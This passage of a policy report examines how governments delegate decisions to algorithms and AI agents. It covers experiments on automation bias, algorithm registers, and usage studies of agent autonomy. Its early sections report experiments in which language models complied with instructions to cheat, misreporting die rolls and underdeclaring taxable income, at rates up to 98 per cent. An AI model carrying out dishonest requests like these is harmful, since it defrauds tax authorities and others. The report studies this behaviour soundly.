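In public administration, setting a goal is the furthest degree of delegation. A manager who tells a system to reduce losses never has to write "accuse people who owe nothing". The experiment gives some reason to expect that managers will use goals to ask for things they would not write into a rule. It is not direct evidence about managers, since the participants cheated to earn a few cents for themselves and had no colleagues or auditors.

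### Agents that refuse

People can also give language models instructions in ordinary words. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for both a human agent and a chatbot. The participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no good evidence that they asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

The human and machine agents, however, behaved very differently. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them more if they did what the writer wanted, but many still refused to cheat. When the instructions called for reporting only sixes, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time.

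In a second, more realistic task, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. This time they asked the machine to cheat slightly more than they asked a human agent to, wanting it to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average, against 85 per cent for the human. The gap is small but would matter to a tax authority with millions of taxpayers. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task.

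The researchers then tried three warnings on the models: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting in the specific task is dishonest, and a flat prohibition. They put each warning either in the background instructions that a company gives a model or at the end of the user's message. The flat prohibition at the end of the user's message worked best. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly refused to cheat after any of the warnings, but the other three mostly kept cheating unless they received that prohibition.

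A user who wants to cheat will not add the prohibition, so the system's operator would have to attach one automatically, and write a new one for each kind of task. Köbis and colleagues also suggest safeguards aimed at people, such as always letting them do the task themselves. After trying every option, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

The researchers used these models in January 2025, and the companies have since replaced them with much more capable ones, so the compliance rates are out of date. The findings on rules, examples and goals will probably hold for longer because they depend on people's behavior and involved only very simple programs.

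Subordinates can informally limit power by refusing orders, and a government that replaces its clerks with software loses that limit unless somebody builds it into the software. It is not a strong limit, since Sandra Palmen's superiors at the Dutch tax authority ignored her memo, but a program applying the same recovery rule would not have written a memo at all.

### Why reviewers agree with machines

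Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice. For example, a caseworker stops a payment because the system's score is high, although the file shows nothing wrong. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, such as a forged payslip in a file with a low score.

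Psychologists first studied these errors in aviation and other monitoring work, long before modern AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced them to how people divide their attention. A reviewer with many files will spend less effort on a question that a machine seems to have answered. Training alone may therefore not help much, since the reviewer may already know that the machine can be wrong.

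Expertise gives only partial protection against bad advice from a machine. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. In 12 of 40 cases the suggestion was deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The rate for very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Part of each drop may mean that good advice helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the cases incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

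The problem persists with newer AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and those who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. Language models may worsen the problem because their fluent explanations make their advice more credible, whether or not it is right.

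People can also trust a machine too little. They learn to ignore it after frequent false alarms, and then they miss the real alarms. So it is not enough for an agency to tell its reviewers to be sceptical, because they need to recognise the cases where the machine is likely to be wrong.

### Following advice that fits a prejudice

Reviewers may also follow a machine's advice selectively, when it matches what they already believe about a group of people, which researchers call selective adherence. This is a particular danger in welfare, where the people under review often belong to groups that officials distrust.

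In work published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both tendencies in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Among 605 people in the first study, the algorithm's prediction was no more persuasive than the expert's, so the results showed no sign of automation bias in this sense.

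The second study, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background and had the same result. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the prediction came from a machine or a human again made no significant difference. If that is right, replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not have protected the teachers.

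The third study tested 1,345 civil servants. They too showed no automation bias, but they did not show selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this study soon after the childcare benefits scandal and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the study could not separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the general public, or show how long such alertness lasts.

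Dutch police officers reacted more like the members of the public. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave them a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when they matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers might well overrule a faulty system, but equally a fair one that contradicted a prejudice.

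### Professionals who oversee a biased system

The largest of these experiments on professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gives the details.

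The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep money that someone had lent them. They trained AI models to predict who would do well. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if a person they chose performed well.

About a third of the professionals received no AI advice. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

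The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

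Even this weak influence changed the results. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. That preference disappeared among those with the fair AI, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women and against Italians. A biased system can evidently bias the decisions of reviewers who ignore most of its advice, because its influence is always in the same direction.

The evidence for selective adherence is weaker than the team's conclusion suggests. According to the conference paper, professionals overrode the fair AI in favour of the applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. But the paper also estimates that those preferences affected choices about equally with either AI or with none, so neither AI made people less prejudiced. The AI need not have made anyone more prejudiced either, because people who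 simply kept their prejudices would agree more often with recommendations that matched them.

Interviews with 13 of the professionals help to explain why. They saw their role as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of fairness. A caseworker whose manager wants savings may do the same. The professionals also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right.

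In another recent hiring experiment, people followed biased advice far more closely. Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to pick three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and memberships signalled their race, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The researchers simulated the AI's advice to control how biased it was. Participants followed severely biased advice about 90 per cent of the time. They came from an online research panel, although the headline of TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes them as recruiters.

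Differences between the tasks probably explain more of the gap between 55 and 90 per cent than differences between the people. Someone choosing between equally good candidates has no reason to reject the machine's suggestion, whereas the European professionals had just stated whether income, education or interview score mattered to them, and were comparing applicants who differed on all three. Human review is likely to be weakest where the file gives the reviewer little basis for a decision other than the machine's suggestion.

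### What review does for 100,000 claimants

Suppose the city benefits office has 100,000 claimants and 1 per cent of them are cheating. Its score flags 90 per cent of the cheats and 5 per cent of the honest claimants. Caseworkers review every flag and correct 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The office then accuses everyone who is still flagged.

- Cheats correctly flagged: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- Honest claimants wrongly flagged: 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950
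- Honest claimants still accused after review: 4,950 × 0.70 = 3,465

The score classifies 95 per cent of all claimants correctly, but 85 per cent of the claimants it flags are honest. Honest claimants outnumber cheats by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than correctly flagging most of the cheats.

Review usefully removes 1,485 false accusations. But even if the caseworkers never clear a cheat by mistake, nearly four in five of the people the office accuses are still honest. To bring that down to one in two, the caseworkers would have to correct 82 per cent of the wrong flags.

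The 30 per cent figure is an assumption. It falls between the rates at which the inexperienced and the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice, but reading mammograms is different from reviewing benefits files, so a real office would have to measure its own rate.

The office could get the same result without reviewers by improving the score until it wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of honest claimants instead of 5, so checking a poor score is not always the best use of people's time. Caseworkers who open only flagged files will also miss the 100 cheats whom the score missed.

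The other difficulty is the time that review takes. At half an hour per file, reviewing 5,850 flags takes 2,925 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs for a year. If reviewers spend five minutes on each file, the total falls below 500 hours, and the office can still say that a person reviewed every case.

### Laws that take reviewers for granted

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies and sorts them into three approaches. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement. Others require that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's advice. A third group requires human involvement to be meaningful, for instance by requiring officials to understand the system.

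All three assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, but Green argues that the evidence contradicts this. People often defer to wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, participants read files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without a risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made them more racially disparate.

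Green's second, political objection is that a promise of human review makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and that when the system fails, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the result rather than the people who chose the system. In this report's terms, the review then makes the delegation look open to challenge when it is not.

He proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of review works. The public would then have a democratic say in whether to accept that justification. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. But the public would have a lot to review, and a council that approves a hundred systems a year might come to review them much as hurried caseworkers review flags.

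Most of the evidence Green reviewed predates chatbots and concerns scores and simple recommendations. The later experiments support his main point, that a law can't make review effective just by requiring it. They give less support to the idea that reviewers are useless. The Dutch civil servants did not favour the machine, and in the benefits office calculation, even a rather poor reviewer spares 1,485 people.

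### Reviews that work better

Reviewers who must decide before they see the machine's recommendation rely on it less when it is wrong. Psychologists call this requirement a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think when they otherwise wouldn't. It takes longer, and in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A manager who surveyed the staff might therefore abandon a design that was reducing over-reliance.

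Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* summarises experiments showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A caseworker can quickly check the explanation "the rent on this form is higher than the declared income", but not "neighbourhood and language skills raised the score", which may just sound authoritative.

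The experiment with 2,784 people suggests a simple improvement, which is to make disagreeing as easy as agreeing. If officials can accept a flag with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it, they have an incentive to agree because it saves time. The office could ask for a short reason in both cases.

In Caliskan's experiment, bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test meant to reveal unconscious associations. The gain is modest and might fade once the test became an annual routine. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend telling reviewers how their past decisions turned out, monitoring overrides for bias and checking the combined results of people and AI. These ideas are sensible and address what the professionals said they lacked, but the experiment did not test them.

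An office could also use a second AI as the reviewer, since it would not get tired, but early evidence suggests that the problem of deference would remain. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes a pilot test in which an AI agent was shown false findings that contradicted a position it had already stated, and its response depended on where the findings seemed to come from. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that audit software rely too much on a scanning program's assurances, and tests remedies originally used on people, including making the model commit to an answer first.

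### From the laboratory to the office

Participants in an experiment usually spend less than an hour on an unfamiliar task, and their mistakes have no consequences for anyone. Officials may do the same work for years. They could get better at spotting a system's typical mistakes, or stop checking its flags after seeing a thousand in a row. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends experimental designs for situations in which the same person encounters an algorithm repeatedly.

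Workload is also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green's remark that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Few laboratory tasks include a queue, a target or a manager who notices how often someone disagrees with the computer. These pressures probably make real reviews worse than those in experiments, but officials also have knowledge that participants lack, and can phone the claimant.

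One study of real officials gives some reason for optimism. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff evidently used other information they had about the families.

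The fault was lucky for researchers, but an office can test its caseworkers without waiting for one. It could add files with known errors to their queue and count how many they catch, as airports do when they add images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff are checking. If the office did this every month, it would know whether its caseworkers corrected 30 per cent of errors or 80, and whether they corrected a smaller share when the queue grew longer.

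## Registers, inventories and usage data as maps of delegated power

A city can learn how well its caseworkers check one system by planting errors in their queue. But its council is responsible for all the systems its departments use, and can't order such tests until it knows what those departments have delegated. It could learn this from a delegation map, a record of which decisions a public body has handed to which systems, who handed them over, within what limits, and how the body could take them back. No national government appears to publish a complete map, but several publish algorithm registers, which list the automated systems they use.

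### What a complete entry contains

A delegation map should list decisions rather than programs, because one program can be used for several decisions. In the badly run city, a second department began using the fraud scores to pursue debts. A list of programs would not have shown this new use, because no program had been added.

Here is an entry for the benefits office in the well-run city. The details are invented, and the numbers come from the earlier calculation about 100,000 claimants.

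| Field | Entry | Condition it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which claims to investigate for fraud | Limited |
| People affected | 100,000 claimants scored each year, of whom 5,850 flagged | Visible |
| Principal and legal basis | City council, by a vote in March 2025 under its legal power to check claims | Authorised |
| System and vendor | Machine-learning model, hosted by the vendor, which must announce every update | Visible |
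| Degree of delegation | The system recommends and a caseworker decides | Limited |
| Limits | No use for debt collection, no automatic suspension of payments | Limited |
| Route of challenge | A letter says that a score played a part; a second caseworker reviews the file on request, and the claimant can then go to a tribunal | Open to challenge |
| Who can switch it off | The head of benefits, on the same day; the council can end the contract with a month's notice | Revocable |
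| What would replace it | Random checks and tip-offs, handled by the present investigators, who last worked this way for a week in May | Revocable |

The last field takes the most work to fill in honestly. Of the 5,850 flagged files, 900 belong to cheats. If the office opened 5,850 files at random, about 60 would belong to cheats, because 1 per cent of claimants cheat. The city can do without the score, but it would catch far fewer cheats, and the council should know that before it has to decide in a hurry.

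The Dutch Social Insurance Bank faced the same problem when it stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), withdrawing such an algorithm leaves officials with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

In the badly run city, the same form, if filled in truthfully, would show an IT manager as the principal, no legal basis, and the vendor as the only party able to change the model. Because an entry is only an official's description, somebody has to check a sample, for instance by asking the head of benefits to switch the score off on a normal working day. With thousands of entries, the council could decide which to examine first by looking at the number of people affected and the share of their income at stake, which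 are rough proxies for Lazar's measures of power.

### What governments publish

The Dutch Algorithm Register probably comes closest to a national map. Its *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 algorithm descriptions on 5 June, up from 1,034 the previous July, and 513 participating organisations. Public bodies had labelled 41 of the systems as high-risk AI and about 650 as "impactful", a category that includes algorithms with direct legal effects on citizens. Many of the systems are simple; one entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first.

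The American inventory is larger because federal agencies report "use cases", including ones they are still developing. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

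NASA alone accounts for a surprising amount of the growth. It reported 425 uses, an increase of roughly 2,260 per cent, which implies that it had listed about 18 the year before. Without NASA, the federal total grew by about 83 per cent instead of 105. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution whether the increase reflected better reporting or more AI, she replied, "It's probably both and also NASA." The doubling in reported uses therefore does not show that delegated power doubled.

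The American rules also leave out much everyday use. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), calls it impracticable to list every use of ordinary commercial software. Agencies must list "high-impact" uses of such software individually, but for other uses they only have to certify once a year that these exist.

Britain's scheme has a narrower scope. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard consists of a template for describing tools and a public collection of completed records. According to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), departments must map their tools and publish a record for any that significantly influences decisions with a public effect or deals directly with the public. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording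 Standard guidance for public sector bodies* gives the example of a machine-learning score that helps determine eligibility for benefits, which would be in scope, whereas a program that converts scanned archives to text would not.

*Designing transparency for government AI* puts the British collection at 125 records by spring 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, a later or slightly different count, lists 136 from 73 public bodies. When a member of parliament asked in February whether the government keeps a register of AI systems, the minister described this standard in reply (Murray 2026, *Government Departments*). The standard does not require a record for an AI system that neither influences public decisions nor deals with the public.

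Canada published its first federal register of AI systems, listing about 400 of them, on 28 November 2025, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced. The Government of Canada calls the register a "minimum viable product". Officials assembled it from impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and other existing documents, and a second version is due by the end of 2026. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026) promises that the register will cover how developers trained each model and how agencies check for bias.

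Groups outside government also track these tools. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, launched a register in February 2023 with 41 tools that the government used to make or inform decisions, and by October it listed 55. According to Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023), entries show what factors a tool relies on and include a warning if the agency has not assessed the tool's effects on privacy or equality. The register also grades transparency. Stuart's *Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making* reports that, of the 55 tools listed in August 2024, 38 had low transparency and only one had high transparency.

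| Record | Latest count | What an entry covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register | 1,450 | Purpose, legal basis, human involvement, data, supplier, impact assessments, status | Who can stop the system, and what would replace it |
| US federal inventory | 3,611 | Purpose, stage of development, supplier; for high-impact uses, also testing, appeals and fail-safes | Legal basis of the decision, number of people affected |
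| UK transparency standard | 125 to 136 | Purpose, owner, supplier, scale of use, human review, appeals, the process it replaced | Whether staff could still do the work themselves |
| Canadian federal register | About 400 | Purpose, users, developer, data, status | Limits, appeals, replacement |
| Public Law Project tracker | 55 | How the tool works, its factors, unequal effects, missing assessments | Whatever the agency has kept secret |

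These forms mostly describe technology. GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), an international comparison of registers, sorts the information they publish by stage of the system's life cycle. That order suits an engineer or an auditor, but a claimant would rather start with who decided to use the system on her and how she can object.

Revocation is the weakest part of nearly every form, as it is of the law. The British question about the earlier process comes close to covering it, but a description of how clerks did the job in 2019 does not show that anyone could do it now.

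### How much the registers leave out

The best measurement of register coverage comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit, which asked 70 central government organisations for inventories of their AI systems and interviewed 11 of them in depth. The organisations reported 433 systems, of which only 5 per cent appeared in the Algorithm Register (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, 2024).

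That figure makes the register look slightly worse than it was. The 433 included 167 experiments and 141 systems no longer in use, leaving about 125 in regular use. But even if all 20 or so registered systems were among those 125, the register would have covered fewer than one in five. About two-thirds of the systems were mainly for internal work, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on citizens.

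The auditors also found an incentive to understate risk. Each organisation classifies its own systems, and those classified as minimal risk have to meet fewer requirements. The same incentive affects registers, because governments usually give priority to registering high-risk systems. An official who calls a fraud score a "work planning tool" can avoid both the safeguards and public disclosure.

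Coverage has improved since then. The Dutch government's *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025*, an annual report on how ministries are run, says that all ministries have finished registering their high-risk AI, meaning the systems they themselves consider high-risk. They added 160 impactful algorithms in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. The report also says that quantity is not enough, and the interior ministry has ordered an audit of whether entries are complete, readable and correctly classified.

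Progress has been slower at some of the agencies that matter most. In June 2025 the Dutch Ministry of Finance counted 84 impactful algorithms at the tax authority, which had dealt with 39 of them and published 35 descriptions. The separate agency that now pays childcare benefits was not due to finish until 2026, at least five years after the scandal brought down a government.

Dutch municipalities run many welfare services, but in July 2025 more than half had registered no algorithms, according to *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025), a statement by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The dashboard for June 2026 shows that 146 of 342 municipalities (43 per cent) still had no published entries. Amsterdam had 69 and Zwolle had none. A municipality with no entries may use no algorithms worth listing, or it may not have checked, and a useful register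 would require it to state which.

Independent lists are another way to check official registers. When the Public Law Project launched its tracker with 41 tools, it said that only six in current use were explained under the official British standard. In Canada, a researcher's database in 2024 contained hundreds of federal uses of AI, while the official list of impact assessments had 18 entries, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The government replied that its list covered only uses with a direct impact on individuals or businesses. This reasonably explains part of the gap, but it again leaves the government to decide what counts as direct.

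Researchers could use two independent lists to estimate how many tools are missing from both, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose an official register lists 50 tools, a tracker lists 40, and 20 appear in both. The register contains half of the tracker's tools. If it also contains half of all tools, the total is 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100. The two lists contain 70 different tools, so about 30 are missing from both. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a tool more likely to be on the other. Tools that agencies hide will tend to be missing from both, so the true total would probably be higher.

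Trackers depend on what agencies will release. Counsel's *Automated state decision making opacity signs signals* notes that a request for someone's personal data needs that person's explicit consent and yields information only about their case. By September 2025 the Public Law Project knew of nine automated tools in British welfare administration, but Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* says the full extent is not public. One known tool looks for fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes the chair of parliament's Public Accounts Committee as saying departments need to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning.

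Australia requires agencies to publish general statements about their use of AI instead of entries for each system. Many of these statements are hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). An agency can also rewrite its statement without telling anyone, so the project described in ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* saves successive versions and compares them. Every register could usefully do the same for its own entries.

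### Delegation outside the registers

Much delegation happens without a purchasing department, when people hand decisions to chatbots and agents on their own initiative. The companies that run these systems hold most of the evidence of this.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, looked for signs that conversations with Claude might leave users less in charge of their own lives. The researchers used AI classifiers to check about 1.5 million conversations for the risk that users would form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. They found a severe risk of false beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of adopted value judgements in about one in 2,100, and of actions against the user's values in about one in 6,000. Some users, for instance, sent romantic messages exactly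 as Claude had written them and later regretted it.

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations would have about 77,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. The researchers could see what people typed but not what happened to them afterwards, so in most cases they measured potential harm. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more favourably than others. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that people have kept control, which weakens the argument that they consented.

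A second Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (McCain and colleagues, 2026), used records from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, to examine what people let agents do. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

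This could be a sensible change in how people supervise, since someone who knows how an agent usually behaves may do better to watch it and step in when needed than to approve every action. People could also be getting tired of approving actions. The logs do not show how many mistakes users missed, so they are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

The researchers also sampled about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions using the text that reached Anthropic, so "involved" might mean that somebody reviewed the action carefully or only pressed a button. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the durations at least are probably out of date.

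Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own work it delegates. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Few organisations publish such estimates, and this one covers the task that Amodei says could lead to a loss of control. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A company should not have to rely on its AI's ratings to learn how much it depends on that AI, and the figure would be more convincing if outside researchers rated a sample of projects.

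People also delegate to personal agents, which act through their private accounts. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its agents, Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

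Those figures come from a company and count accounts, so they don't cover what the agents are allowed to do or how often users withdraw permission. A user can usually disconnect an account, which makes this delegation easier to revoke than a city's contract. People affected by someone else's agent may have less protection. If a landlord's agent sorts emails from would-be tenants, those tenants are in much the same position as the claimants at the benefits office, and no public register would list the agent.

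Private and public delegation overlap when officials bring their own tools to work. Bright and colleagues (2024) surveyed 938 British public service professionals for *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* and found that 22 per cent were already using generative AI. A caseworker who pastes a claimant's file into a chatbot and asks whether it looks suspicious has delegated part of a decision, even though the city hasn't bought or authorised the tool. An inventory based on purchases would miss this. An anonymous staff survey would probably catch more of it than requiring staff to report themselves.

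### From a list of systems to a map of power

Even a complete list would cover each system separately, but some power exists only in the connections between systems. For instance, an error in the income figures from the Dutch tax computers can reduce someone's benefit even when the benefits program works perfectly. To show these connections, each entry would have to list the systems that supply its data and the decisions that use its results. A claimant could then trace a mistake to the office that can correct it.

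A shared vendor can also link separate register entries. A register might hold 20 entries, each for a city with 100,000 claimants, and only sorting them by vendor would show that one company's model scores two million people. The Dutch form has a field for the supplier, so anyone could attempt this sum if public bodies named the company consistently. They would also have to disclose whose model the supplier has built on, because a city may buy from a local firm that depends on one of a few large AI companies.

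Small delegations can also add up within one office. For the benefits office that AI agents took over one job at a time, each register entry would describe a limited task with an official in charge, and only someone who read the entries together would notice how much had been delegated in total. According to a letter to parliament, the Dutch government has taken a small step toward this combined view by surveying its executive agencies about one kind of decision, the automated selection of cases for checks. Because such a survey starts from what agencies do to people, it is more likely than a register to show how tools combine.

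The hardest thing to see in a list of software is whether an agency has lost the people who could take the work back. An agency could record how many of its staff have done the task without the system in the past year, and how long staff would need to clear a backlog. As experienced people left, the staff count would fall and the clearance time would rise, even if the program stayed the same.

Of the 141 systems that organisations had ended, the Dutch auditors found that 82 had performed as expected or better. The reasons for ending systems included a lack of capacity to develop them further. Governments can evidently give up AI that works, which is somewhat reassuring. But AI was not yet widespread in central government, and dropping a recent or small project is much easier than replacing a system that has calculated every payment for ten years.

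### The cost of publishing and the case for secrecy

In a letter to parliament setting out the Dutch government's timetable, one ministry warns that registration requires scarce IT staff and specialist knowledge. If an entry took three working days, 1,450 entries would take about 20 years of one person's time. Spread over more than 500 organisations, that is not much, but a small town might have only one employee who understands its software and might need that person to maintain it.

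This is a reason to vary the length of entries, from a line at most for a program that schedules meetings to all nine fields for a fraud score. Vendors could also fill in the technical parts once for all their customers, so that each city would only have to describe its own legal basis, limits and replacement.

The Dutch data protection authority wants a legal duty to register, but the government has declined to introduce one for now. It prefers agreements with ministries and an audit of the results. Agreements have clearly raised the number of registrations, but they work best with organisations that were willing to take part. A duty would do more to reach towns that have published nothing, especially if it required them to declare that they had checked whether they had anything to register.

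Secrecy has a stronger justification in policing and defence. The US Justice Department says its inventory is incomplete because it withheld some information under legal restrictions on sharing, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. OMB's guidance exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from certifying their use of commercial AI. The Dutch ministries' totals exclude the armed forces. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that British officials are also weighing transparency against cyber threats, since a detailed description of a system may help attackers.

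These objections apply to some fields much more than others. An attacker might benefit from knowing a model's version or which official can shut it down, but would gain little from knowing where a claimant can appeal. A government could show the sensitive fields only to auditors and judges, and tell the public how many entries it has withheld entirely.

Military systems would need a fuller version of the same arrangement, because even their purpose may be secret. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could hold the records on these systems. After the strike on the school in Minab, its members could have looked up which systems helped to select targets, whether any of them was a language model, and how much time an officer was supposed to have to check each target.

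## Rules for controlling delegation and evidence that they work

A council with a complete delegation map would know what its departments had delegated, but it would still need rules about what they may delegate and on what terms. Governments have written many such rules since 2019, and auditors have begun to check whether agencies follow them. Hardly anyone has measured whether the rules make the people subject to delegated decisions better off.

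### Authorising a delegation

The most direct way to authorise a delegation is to pass a law that names the decision and the part a system may play in it. Under the GDPR, most public bodies are already expected to have such a law before they fully automate a significant decision. The law can fail in court, as the one behind SyRI did, but it gives opponents something definite to challenge. If a manager had simply bought the program out of the IT budget, opponents would have to discover that it existed before they could sue.

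Authorisation is a weak control if the people who give it don't know what they are approving. The proposal that Australia's Cabinet approved in 2015 did not mention income averaging. Governments could require every proposal to automate decisions to include a few worked examples. Ministers might have asked more questions if the proposal had included the example of a student who reported her earnings truthfully and received a demand for A$6,435.

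Lawmakers can also reserve decisions to people, as Finland and Italy do in different ways, or ban a use altogether. The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, bans a few uses. Since February 2025, it has prohibited using AI to predict, from profiling alone, that a particular person will commit a crime. A ban is easier to enforce than a rule reserving decisions to people, because an official who approves everything the computer proposes is still the decision-maker on paper. But police can avoid this ban by not relying on profiling "alone", the same loophole that "solely" creates in Article 22.

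### Canada's four levels

Canada has some of the most detailed limits on automated government systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and covers federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgement in decisions about people and businesses. Its requirements grow stricter as a system's likely impact increases.

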